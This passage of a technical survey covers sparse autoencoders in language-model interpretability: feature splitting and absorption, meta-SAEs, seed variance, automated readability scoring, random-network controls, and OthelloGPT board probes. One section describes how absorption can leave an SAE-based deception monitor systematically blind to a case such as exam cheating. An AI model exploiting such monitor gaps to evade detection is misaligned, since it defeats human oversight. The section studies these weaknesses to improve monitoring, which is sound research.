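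These narrow latents may match real features of the model, or, as Till suspected, the SAE may have built them from separate features for "the" and for subjects. Bricken and colleagues accepted that their sparsity penalty might be too strong, but thought at least some of the narrow features were real. Separate features can only add their effects, so the score for "Lagrangian" after "the" in a physics text would be the contribution from "the" plus the contribution from physics. The model could not raise the score further only when both are present. A feature for the combination would let it do that and make sharper predictions.

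Comparing dictionaries of different sizes also gave some evidence for this. The smallest dictionary contained latents that fired on every instance of a single token, such as "P" at the start of a word. Such a feature is of little use in an MLP, because the model can learn which tokens usually follow "P" without it. Larger dictionaries contained many latents for "P" in different contexts, each with different effects on the next token, which is a more plausible function for an MLP.

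A decoder direction that was just the sum of the directions for "the" and machine learning would also promote "dataset" and "classifier", so the narrower predictions don't show whether the latent represents more than that sum. A better test would be whether the narrow latent promotes these words by more than the two separate effects combined.

### Sorting the latents of a larger SAE

Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to find out what a larger SAE adds to a smaller one. They add the contribution of a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller SAE's reconstruction. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now counts it twice. They call this a reconstruction latent, and it has to replace its counterparts in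 the smaller SAE rather than be added alongside them.

Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they were sorted by a rule of thumb. On the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, a latent in the larger SAE counts as novel if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE. By this rule, 657 latents in a 1,536-latent SAE were novel relative to a 768-latent SAE. Adding all of them to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error is about 18% lower than the smaller SAE's, so the novel latents account for roughly half of the difference.

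One latent in the larger SAE fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error is 22% higher when this latent is active than when it is inactive, compared with 13% for the larger SAE. The smaller SAE misses something about these inputs, rather than just describing them more coarsely.

The other 879 latents each resemble at least one of the 768 latents in the smaller SAE. Because there are 111 more latents in the first group than in the second, at least 111 must share a counterpart with another latent. The true number is higher if some of the 768 have no counterpart. These figures therefore prove only a modest amount of splitting for one doubling of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues also found latents that resemble several latents in the smaller SAE, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and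 "square". They gave examples but did not count them.

### Breaking latents into parts

Leask and colleagues looked for composition more directly by training a meta-SAE, which takes the decoder directions of another SAE as its data and breaks them into a smaller set of directions called meta-latents. Till had proposed a similar check for "the" in mathematical prose, but the meta-SAE covers every latent and does not require anyone to guess the parts.

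One meta-SAE, trained on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents, had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them for each latent. It split a latent that fires on Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. By comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions in a 768-dimensional space would explain only about 5% of another random direction.

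A language model could also usually identify a latent from descriptions of its parts. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, picked the latent's own description out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many meta-latents closely matched latents in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, which suggests that large SAEs partly recombine what smaller ones represent separately.

The combinations may be real features of the model rather than products of the SAE. A real feature for Einstein, for example, might well have a direction near those for "scientist" and "German". Bricken and colleagues expected features with similar effects on the output to have similar directions, and Prieto and colleagues found such overlap in small networks for words that occur together. With either kind of overlap, a meta-SAE would break up a genuine feature in the same way. Some of the parts look more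 like associations than components. The latent for the Android operating system, for example, broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

The meta-SAE shows that latents in a large dictionary are not independent of one another. For example, the model does not keep Einstein and other German scientists apart as concepts, even when the dictionary has separate latents for them. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

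### Different starting weights, different latents

If an SAE recovered a model's own features, training it again should give the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on the MLP outputs of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, using an algorithm that maximized the average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction both produced it, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

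Only 42% of the latents were shared. The figure was 30% for two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in the much larger Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents are interpretable. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when it is active, compared with an average of 0.72 across latents. Latents that recurred in more SAEs were easier to describe on average, but a single training run still misses many interpretable latents.

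Leask and colleagues had found that 94% of latents had a close match in another SAE of the same size. They used ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, while most SAEs in the seed experiments were TopK, so overlap depends on how researchers train the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that SAEs with an L1 penalty vary less. They also found that overlap falls as the dictionary grows and rises with longer training. The SAE loss has many local optima, and a larger dictionary seems to offer more ways to reach a different one.

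Raw activations have an advantage here because a model's neurons are the same for everyone who studies it, whether they are hidden MLP units or coordinates of the residual stream. A linear probe trained by logistic regression with the usual regularisation also does not depend on its starting weights, since it has only one best solution for a given set of labelled examples.

However, latents may carry over from one model to another better than neurons do. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers from different starting weights and fitted an SAE to each. They matched each latent in the first model with the most similar latent in the second, and the median correlation between their activations was 0.72. For MLP neurons, it was 0.46. Part of the gap may arise because each latent had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron had only 512.

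### Testing latents on first letters

Absorption is easier to measure than composition because measuring it requires only one concept with a known answer. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They trained a logistic regression probe for each letter on the residual stream at the new word's token, keeping a fifth of the words for testing. They then looked for the latent in each SAE whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

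Each letter usually had an obvious candidate latent, but no SAE's latents classified first letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with few active latents, the letter latents had high precision and low recall, so they were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In SAEs with many active latents, they had low precision and high recall.

When the latent for words beginning with S fails on "short", a "short" latent supplies the S information instead. The main S latent comes from an SAE at layer 3 with an L0 of 59, and its F1 is 0.81. The decoder direction of the "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of the S direction. When the team set the "short" latent to zero, the model's preference for the right letter fell sharply.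 Setting it to zero had no significant effect once they had removed the S component from its direction, so the model was relying on the S information in that latent.

To count such cases, they first had to allow for ordinary splitting. An SAE might have one latent for words beginning with a capital L and another for words beginning with a lowercase l, instead of one for both. They trained probes on the best latent, then the best two, and so on, and treated an additional latent as part of a split if it raised F1 by more than 0.03. Next, they collected the words that the probe on the raw activations got right but that activated none of these latents. For each of these words, they estimated how much each active latent contributed to the model's answer. A word counts as absorbed if one latent contributes far more than any other and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.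 The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe got right.

The rate is probably too low, because it leaves out words where the main latent still fires weakly and words where several latents share the S component. Even so, the team found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including several hundred from Gemma Scope and others they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider SAEs and sparser SAEs had higher rates.

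This measure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the first letter to a later token. SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, therefore drops the step that estimates the effect on the model's answer. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains that SAEBench instead measures how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction. This allows comparisons across all layers but no longer checks that the model uses the information.

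### Why absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues also proved that an SAE gains from absorption whenever one feature implies another. Let f₁ be the direction for "begins with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length 1. The word "short" always has both, so its activation is f₁ + f₂. Let δ be the amount of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and give the two latents these weights:

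| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Value on other S words | Value on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Begins with S" | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ | 1 | 1 − δ |
| "Short" | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ | 0 | 1 |

The reconstruction error for "short" is always zero, because (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) equals f₁ + f₂ for every δ. But the two activations add up to 2 − δ, so the L1 penalty is lowest when δ = 1, where the general latent does not activate on "short".

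In the proof, the second decoder direction grows longer as δ increases, but SAEs trained with an L1 penalty normally keep every decoder direction at length 1. With that restriction, the "short" latent needs a value of √(1 + δ²). The total then falls from 2 to about 1.41 rather than to 1, so the conclusion is the same. Complete absorption also leaves one fewer latent active, so training favors absorption in TopK SAEs as well.

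Absorption can occur under less favourable conditions than the composition Till described. Composition was worthwhile only if a pair of features was common enough to justify giving up another feature's latent. Because "short" already has its own latent, the SAE loses nothing by absorbing the "begins with S" feature into it. The SAE benefits however rare the word is, as long as "short" always begins with S.

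The team confirmed this with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only together with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature, even though it had enough latents for all four. When the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time, absorption was only partial, and the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present.

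### A deception latent that stays silent

Chanin and colleagues warn that what happened with first letters could also happen with bias or deceptive behaviour. In a made-up example, an SAE has a latent that fires on fraud, forged documents and lies to a friend. A researcher reads the texts that activate it most strongly, labels it "deception" and uses it to monitor a model. The SAE also has a latent for cheating in exams. Cheating in an exam always involves deception, so training can move the deception component into the exam latent and stop the general latent from firing on exam cheating. The monitor then misses cases where the model helps someone cheat in an exam.

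As with "short", reading the texts that activate the latent does not reveal the exceptions. The misses are also systematic. A detector with a gap for exams will miss every attempt to cheat on one, whereas a detector that misses a random fifth of cases will eventually catch someone who cheats repeatedly.

The activations still contain the information. In the proof above, the general latent's decoder direction remains f₁ however strong the absorption is. The raw activation of "short" along that direction is 1, the same as for any other word beginning with S. In principle, a researcher could therefore use the SAE to find a direction for deception without labels, then measure the raw activations along it. In a real model this measurement would be noisier, because other features overlap with the direction and the measurement skips the encoder, which normally filters out some of that interference.

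### Designs meant to reduce these faults

Several newer SAE designs are meant to prevent splitting and absorption. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first part of the dictionary has its own reconstruction, which gets worse if the latent for S is in that part and doesn't activate on "short". OrtSAE penalises similarity between decoder directions, so a "short" latent that contains the S direction increases the penalty.

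In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a penalty computed across a batch of inputs. They pair each latent with the one whose decoder direction is most similar, treat each latent's activations across the batch as a vector, and add the two vectors' lengths. Suppose a concept is present at strength 1 in 16 inputs. If one latent covers all 16, its vector has length √16 = 4. If two latents cover eight each, their vectors' lengths add up to about 5.7. The new penalty is therefore lower when one latent covers the whole concept, whereas an L1 penalty is 16 in both cases. The new penalty also discourages absorption in a similar way, but only under a condition that held for 88% of the absorbed pairs they checked.

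They trained each of these designs on the residual streams of three models, with 65,536 latents and about 100 active at a time. The baseline is BatchTopK, which the other three designs build on.

| SAE design | Absorption, Gemma 2 2B | Absorption, Llama 3 8B | Absorption, Qwen3 8B | Average highest cosine, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 14.7% | 0.7% | 0.33 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 3.5% | 0.3% | 0.19 |
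| OrtSAE | 8.2% | 9.8% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| C2R | 6.6% | 4.1% | 0.2% | 0.10 |

On Gemma and Llama, the newer designs remove between a third and four fifths of the absorption, but none removes all of it. Matryoshka SAEs remove the most on both models. Jin and colleagues prefer their own design, C2R, because Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct less accurately, but the difference is small. Matryoshka scored 0.960 and C2R 0.963 on a scale where 1 means that replacing the activations with the reconstruction leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Absorption varies more between models than between designs, so a rate measured on one model is a poor guide to the rate on another. Ordinary TopK SAEs on Gemma reached 30% in one test, while even the baseline on Qwen stayed below 1%.

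Splitting was rare by comparison. In Gemma, all four designs used 27 to 29 latents on average for the 26 letters. This measure counts only splits that noticeably improve a classifier, and first letters may be less prone to splitting than broad subjects such as mathematics.

The last column is meant to measure composition. It gives the cosine similarity between each latent and the most similar other latent, averaged over the dictionary. OrtSAE and C2R both penalise this similarity in training, so their low values are expected and do not prove that the latents stand for simpler concepts.

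*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds a hierarchy of latents into the SAE. Each specific latent has a parent and can fire only when the parent fires, so it cannot completely replace its parent. A latent can still have the wrong parent, and a latent on another branch can still absorb a concept. On GPT-2 Small with 24,000 latents, absorption and splitting were about as low as in Matryoshka SAEs, and composition was slightly worse. The rigid structure also left many latents that never fire.

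Their work also shows why it is hard to find hierarchies by looking at which latents fire together. One latent fired mainly on expressions of time such as "weekdays" and "morning", but it also fired very weakly, for no apparent reason, on "Republican" and "Democrat". Another latent, for those two words, was therefore active only when the time latent was, which made it look like a more specific version of the time latent.

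Cao and colleagues also tested Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one after another. These had the most accurate reconstructions but did worse than ordinary TopK SAEs on absorption and splitting. As in the artificial data, more accurate reconstruction did not mean better latents.

### Larger dictionaries and human concepts

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger dictionaries contain more of the concepts people care about. They used two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, because large collections of images already have human labels. One collection labels birds with attributes such as a striped belly, and another labels the objects in everyday scenes. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents on the models' final representation of each image. For each labelled attribute, they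 looked for up to three latents that together fired on the right images. Larger dictionaries offer more chances of a lucky match, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

For CLIP and the bird images, the match was best at 512 latents for BatchTopK SAEs and 256 for Matryoshka SAEs, and declined at larger sizes. TopK SAEs kept improving up to 2,048. But some matches could be coincidental, since a latent might respond to a background that often appears with a certain bird. To check this, the team used an image generator to change only one attribute in a photograph and tested whether the matching latents switched on or off as they should. On this test, the TopK SAEs peaked at a small size and then got much worse, even as their matching scores rose. For everyday scenes, most designs also declined at the largest sizes, though Matryoshka SAEs did best at 2,048.

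Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes. The best size for a language model may be quite different, since its activations cover far more varied material than photographs of birds. In their tests, a linear probe on the raw representations matched the human labels much better than the latents of any SAE, as a linear probe also did for first letters in Gemma.

### Choosing between latents and raw activations

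A researcher who can name a concept and collect labelled examples should start with a probe on the raw activations. The probe also shows how good a latent is, because absorbed cases are visible only when something else detects them. If the latent matches the probe on nearly every example, the researcher can use it with some confidence. If not, a Matryoshka SAE or a group of latents may work better.

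Without labels, researchers can trust a latent more when it fires than when it doesn't, at least in a fairly sparse SAE, where a latent's concept is usually present when it fires. A researcher can use a latent for deception to find texts worth reading, but a text on which it doesn't fire may still be deceptive. The lack of a latent for a concept also doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, since another SAE trained on the same activations might have a latent for it.

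These rates are not a reason to go back to single neurons. None of these studies measured how many S words the best single coordinate of the residual stream would miss, so an absorption rate of 19% looks bad only in comparison with a probe. Finding out whether latents are better than neurons requires experiments that run the same test on both.

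## How readable single units are: ratings of latents and neurons

The oldest argument for SAEs is that their latents are more readable than neurons, so a short description better predicts when a latent will be active. Human raters have tested this on small samples, but dictionaries have thousands or millions of latents, so most ratings come from language models.

### How a unit gets its score

OpenAI researchers introduced the automated method in 2023 to describe neurons. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to latents as follows:

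1. Run the model on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long. Record the unit's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations, show five of them to GPT-4 and ask what the unit responds to.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the unit's activation on each token of ten other fragments, five that activate the unit strongly and five random ones.
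4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the unit's score.

One latent described as "legal terms and court case references" scored only 0.19, while another, for the letter W and words beginning with it, scored 0.55.

An incomplete description can still score fairly well. Suppose a unit responds to two unrelated things and has activations of 0, 0, 9, 0 and 7 on five tokens. If the description covers only the first, the predicted activations might be 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0, which have a correlation of 0.73 with the real values.

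Newer versions ask a language model yes-or-no questions instead. In detection scoring, the model decides which texts activate the unit. In fuzzing, it sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the unit. If half the right answers are yes, guessing scores 0.5, so these scores are not comparable with correlations. Jin and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's judgments with people's and found 97.3% agreement, with a correlation of 0.74. But according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), the details of the procedure account for most of the variation in scores, so comparisons between latents and neurons are meaningful only when both have gone through the same procedure.

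### Latents compared with neurons

Bricken and colleagues compared latents with the hidden MLP units of their one-layer model, which have a privileged basis and are therefore a stronger baseline than other kinds of neuron. Adam Jermyn, one of the team, rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. Many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning when judged only by their strongest activations, so the team divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them.

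Jermyn rated 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons on a 14-point scale. A unit could earn up to 3 points for confidence in the description, 5 for how well the active tokens fitted it, 3 for how well the unit's effects on the next token fitted it and 3 for how specific it was. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not even guess what it represented. The median for intervals from latents was 12, and the team found latents scoring above 8 quite readable.

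For example, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the team's Arabic script latent fires and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. When they searched the top 20 examples for each of the 512 neurons, they found Arabic in only one example, for one neuron.

Claude 2 also predicted the activations of latents much better than those of neurons. In a third test, Claude used the descriptions to judge which tokens each unit makes more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is the most convincing of the three tests, because an SAE learns only from activations, not from how later parts of the model use them.

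Cunningham and colleagues compared latents with coordinates of the residual stream in Pythia 70M. They scored 150 units of each kind, along with random directions and the directions found by two older methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds axes along which the activations vary most, and ICA finds axes whose values are as independent of one another as possible.

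The latents scored far higher than everything else in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth. ICA scored about as well in layer 4, and in layer 5, the last, the latents were barely better than the alternatives. The coordinates were a weaker baseline than ICA because they were no more readable than random directions, as one would expect without a privileged basis.

For hidden MLP units, many latents were more readable than the neurons, but many others never fired. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half of the latents might be active enough to score.

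They also found that SAEs with fewer latents than the residual stream has dimensions were about as readable as larger ones. The gain in readability therefore doesn't require more latents than dimensions, and it isn't evidence of superposition.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained an SAE with about a million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model and compared its latents with MLP neurons from earlier layers. They first inspected 50 random latents and 50 random neurons by hand. The neurons were much harder to interpret and typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

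They then had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and predict their activations. The latents again scored significantly higher on average. In a third test, Claude rated how well each unit's description fitted the text that activated it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match), and the latents were more specific than neurons from the preceding layer. The comparison shows that someone looking for readable units in this model would do better with the SAE than with the MLP neurons. It doesn't show how readable the same activations are with and without an SAE, because the latents and neurons came from different places in the model.

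*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* also reports, in its review of earlier work, that latents tend to score higher than individual neurons. It notes that scores fall as dictionaries grow, but Cunningham and colleagues did not find this drop in their much smaller dictionaries.

One objection is that sparse units are easier to describe, whatever they represent. A latent is inactive on nearly all text, whereas a residual stream coordinate is positive on roughly half of it. Cunningham and colleagues set the coordinates' negative values to zero, but the coordinates were still active far more often than the latents. They report that the SAE's ability to ignore weak activations does not explain the difference in scores. The latents also scored higher when the team used only random text for scoring. Even if sparsity does explain much of the advantage, an SAE is supposed to provide sparse units, and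 a researcher who wants readable units benefits either way. The objection matters more for a researcher who wants to infer that the model itself uses the latents.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested that inference by training SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with wholly or partly random weights. The models had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. Another kept the trained token embeddings and randomized the rest. A third used the models' weights from before training.

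The researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In smaller models, the trained version scored more clearly above the random one. In a control where every occurrence of a token received a new random embedding, scores were close to chance, which shows that the method does not give high scores to all latents.

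The results make sense because text is already sparse. Any given word is absent from most sentences, and a random network preserves much of this structure. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of features, x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix W. The output is

Wx = a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂) + …

Although the features' directions have changed, their strengths are the same and most are still zero, so an SAE trained on the output can find latents for the same features, such as individual words. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may even make their inputs sparser, but leave open how much this contributes.

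Bricken and colleagues saw something similar in 2023, when they trained an SAE on their one-layer model after shuffling its weights. According to their appendix, latents from the shuffled model had a higher median automated score than those from the trained model, although Heap and colleagues cite the experiment as one where automated scores distinguished random from trained models. Many latents from the shuffled model fired on a single token, such as "span" or "nature", which made them trivial to describe. Among the latents that did not, those from the trained model scored higher, and those from the shuffled model scored about as poorly as polysemantic neurons.

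Two of the other tests did distinguish the trained model from the shuffled one. Jermyn's ratings favoured latents from the trained model. When Claude judged which tokens a unit makes more likely, the median score was 74% for latents from the trained model and 50%, the level expected from guessing, for those from the shuffled one. A latent whose description also predicts its effect on the output is therefore much better evidence about the model than one that is only readable.

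Heap and colleagues found another difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens activate each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In random models, latents at every depth responded mostly to single words. The team claims only that average readability scores can't show whether SAEs have found what trained models have learned, not that SAEs miss it.

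These controls don't affect the comparison with neurons, because a latent for "span" is easier to read than a neuron that responds to four unrelated things. But much of the readability of latents may come from the text rather than from anything the model has learned.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the model intact and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B and compared ordinary ones with three restricted kinds. In the first, the decoder directions were random and fixed. In the second, training could change the decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the third, the encoder directions were random and fixed, so training could adjust only the decoder and the threshold at which each latent fires.

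To measure readability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 latents from each SAE and then judged which of 100 texts activated them. The average accuracy was 0.90 for ordinary SAEs and 0.87 for the best restricted ones, which were of the second kind. The team also ran two tests of usefulness. Sparse probing picks the single latent that best indicates a labelled concept, such as the sentiment of a review, and measures how well it classifies new examples. Causal editing changes latents to alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving other facts alone. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

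| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No restricted SAE did as well as the ordinary one on both sparse probing and causal editing. The paper's summary says that restricted SAEs match ordinary ones, citing scores of 0.69 versus 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 versus 0.72 for causal editing. But the 0.69 comes from an SAE with a random decoder, and the 0.73 from a different SAE whose decoder could move a little. Across three layers in two models, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on these tests, although the differences were often small.

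The second kind of SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could therefore turn every latent a long way towards a meaningful direction, and it could adjust the encoder freely. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent could reach a given feature's exact direction is practically zero, but a latent doesn't need the exact direction to be useful. When they raised the required similarity to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 to a perpendicular direction, causal editing fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and sparse probing from 0.66 to 0.64. These losses are still smaller than one would expect if the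 scores depended on having the right directions.

SAEs with a random encoder are a better test of what sparsity alone can do. Each latent fires when the activation vector reaches far enough along a random direction. With 160 of 73,728 latents active at a time, the average latent fires on about one token in 460. About 30% of these latents scored above 0.7 for readability, probably because the model gives similar texts similar activations, so a random direction with a high enough threshold will sometimes pick out a group of related texts. But ordinary latents averaged 0.90, so training the encoder makes a large difference.

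The experiment shows that high scores do not prove that an SAE has found the model's own features. The team's results on artificial data also show this, because the SAEs reconstructed activations well but recovered few of the features. The experiment does not show that ordinary latents are no better than random ones, and it did not include neurons.

### Why faulty latents can score well

A latent that has split or combined with another is often easier to describe than the one a researcher would have wanted. A latent for "blue square" gets an accurate description and a high score even if the model represents colour and shape separately, and so does a latent for the word "the" in machine learning text. Cunningham and colleagues describe a latent that fires only on apostrophes, in contrast to a residual stream coordinate that represents different things at different strengths. But the latent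 does not fire on every apostrophe, and two other latents cover contractions such as "I'll" and "don't".

Absorption barely affects the score either. Suppose 8% of words begin with S, and a latent for such words misses a fifth of them. A test might use 50 words on which the latent fires and 50 on which it does not. The missed words make up only 1.7% of the words on which it does not fire, so about one will appear in the test. A judge who applies the description "words beginning with S" perfectly will therefore still be right about 99% of the time.

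Experiments have confirmed that readability is largely separate from these faults. Jin and colleagues designed a training penalty that greatly reduced absorption in Gemma 2 2B but did not significantly change readability scores, measured on 128 latents per SAE. Bolik and colleagues scored the latents that switch off when a noun gains an adjective. These tended to score only slightly lower than both the latents that stayed on and randomly chosen ones.

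Most ratings measure specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the latent fires. Absorption is a failure of sensitivity, which is whether the latent fires when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity much harder to measure because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. They did check that their Golden Gate Bridge latent fires on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. Klotz and colleagues could test sensitivity more thoroughly with their labelled images, but such a test depends on the quality of the labels and covers only labelled concepts.

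Scores that rely on the strongest activations can also make a latent look more specific than it is. Almost all the tokens that strongly activate the latent for Arabic script are Arabic, but only 25% of those that barely activate it are. Templeton and colleagues saw the same pattern in the Golden Gate Bridge latent, which fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They argue that strong activations matter most because they have the largest effect on the model. Still, a researcher who treats any activation above zero as a sign of the concept will get many false positives that the top examples gave no reason to expect.

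### A test for hidden mixtures and duplicates

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose a stricter standard. They argue that latents should form a set of "atomic interpretable units" that match concepts one to one. The set should also cover all the relevant concepts, contain no latents that never fire and use only a few latents on any input. They think single neurons can't meet this standard because superposition mixes several concepts in each.

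They give the example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A common scoring method would miss this mixture because a random sample of text will probably contain neither. A description that mentions only Socrates will then appear perfect, since the judge can correctly answer "inactive" every time. Tests with equal numbers of active and inactive texts avoid this problem, but they do not check whether a description distinguishes strong activations from weaker ones.

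Their test, DAME, uses three texts on which the latent has low, medium and high activation. A language model must order the texts by activation using only the latent's description, and guessing would succeed one time in six. To validate the test, they compared the correct description of each of 80 artificial latents with one that reversed high and medium activations. DAME scored the correct description higher in all 80 cases. A method that predicts activations on a fixed scale did so in 67, and yes-or-no methods in at most 22.

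DAME also accounts for how much each latent contributes. Zhang and Wang define a latent's dominance as its average share of the total activation on an input. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the total activation, and in some SAEs they supplied more than 30%. An average over all latents gives these latents almost no weight, although they appear in a large share of any explanation researchers build from the SAE.

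Zhang and Wang tested more than 600 SAEs and over 28,000 latents. The order was right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small but appeared in 65% of the SAEs. It was largest for BatchTopK SAEs, at 5.9 percentage points, and was not significant for Gated or JumpReLU SAEs. Both rates are well above the 17% expected from guessing, so dominant latents are still fairly readable, though less so than the rest.

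The dominant latents also had more near-duplicates. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent. Some of these near-duplicates fire in different contexts but have nearly the same effect, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In about a fifth of the pairs with similar decoder directions, the two latents fired in largely separate places. In another 15%, one latent fired in most of the places where the other did.

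One pair of latents came from an SAE trained on Pythia 160M. The first fires on "the", and the second on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Zhang and Wang then added each latent's decoder direction to the model's activations on 18 prompts where neither latent was active. Both directions made "aim" more likely as the next token in most of the prompts.

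This pair may not be a mistake. "The" and "whose" both come before nouns, so a model could have separate features for them that promote many of the same words and therefore have similar directions. Either way, someone who reads the latents separately could describe both accurately without noticing that they do much the same thing.

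## Board-game models: recovering the state of the board

Readability scores cannot show whether a latent matches anything the model represents. Board games make this testable because a program can replay the moves and give the exact state of the board after each one.

### Models that never see the board

Li and colleagues introduced OthelloGPT in 2023. It is a small transformer with a 512-dimensional residual stream, trained to predict the next move in 20 million randomly generated Othello games, written as lists of moves. Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour, so predicting legal moves seems to require keeping track of the board. ChessGPT has the same architecture and was trained on 16 million human chess games.

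The first linear probes on OthelloGPT did poorly because they classified discs as black or white. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda pointed out that the model plays both sides, so representing discs as "mine" or "yours" is more natural. Probes for these categories are more than 99% accurate, and changing the activations along the probe directions changes the model's moves.

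Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, also checked for a second copy of the board. They removed the probe directions from the residual stream after layer 5 and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, chance level for three options, so there was no second linear copy. The contents of each square are therefore about as close to known input features as a trained model offers, since they are a property of the data and the model also uses them.

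### Nine features out of 180

In early 2024, an SAE trained on OthelloGPT appeared to miss nearly all of the features that describe the board. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, "mine" or "yours", which makes 192 features. Linear probes detected 180 of them well, and the other 12 belonged to the four central squares, which are occupied from the start of the game. The researchers used their own version of the model and gave the SAE 1,024 latents for the residual stream at layer 6.

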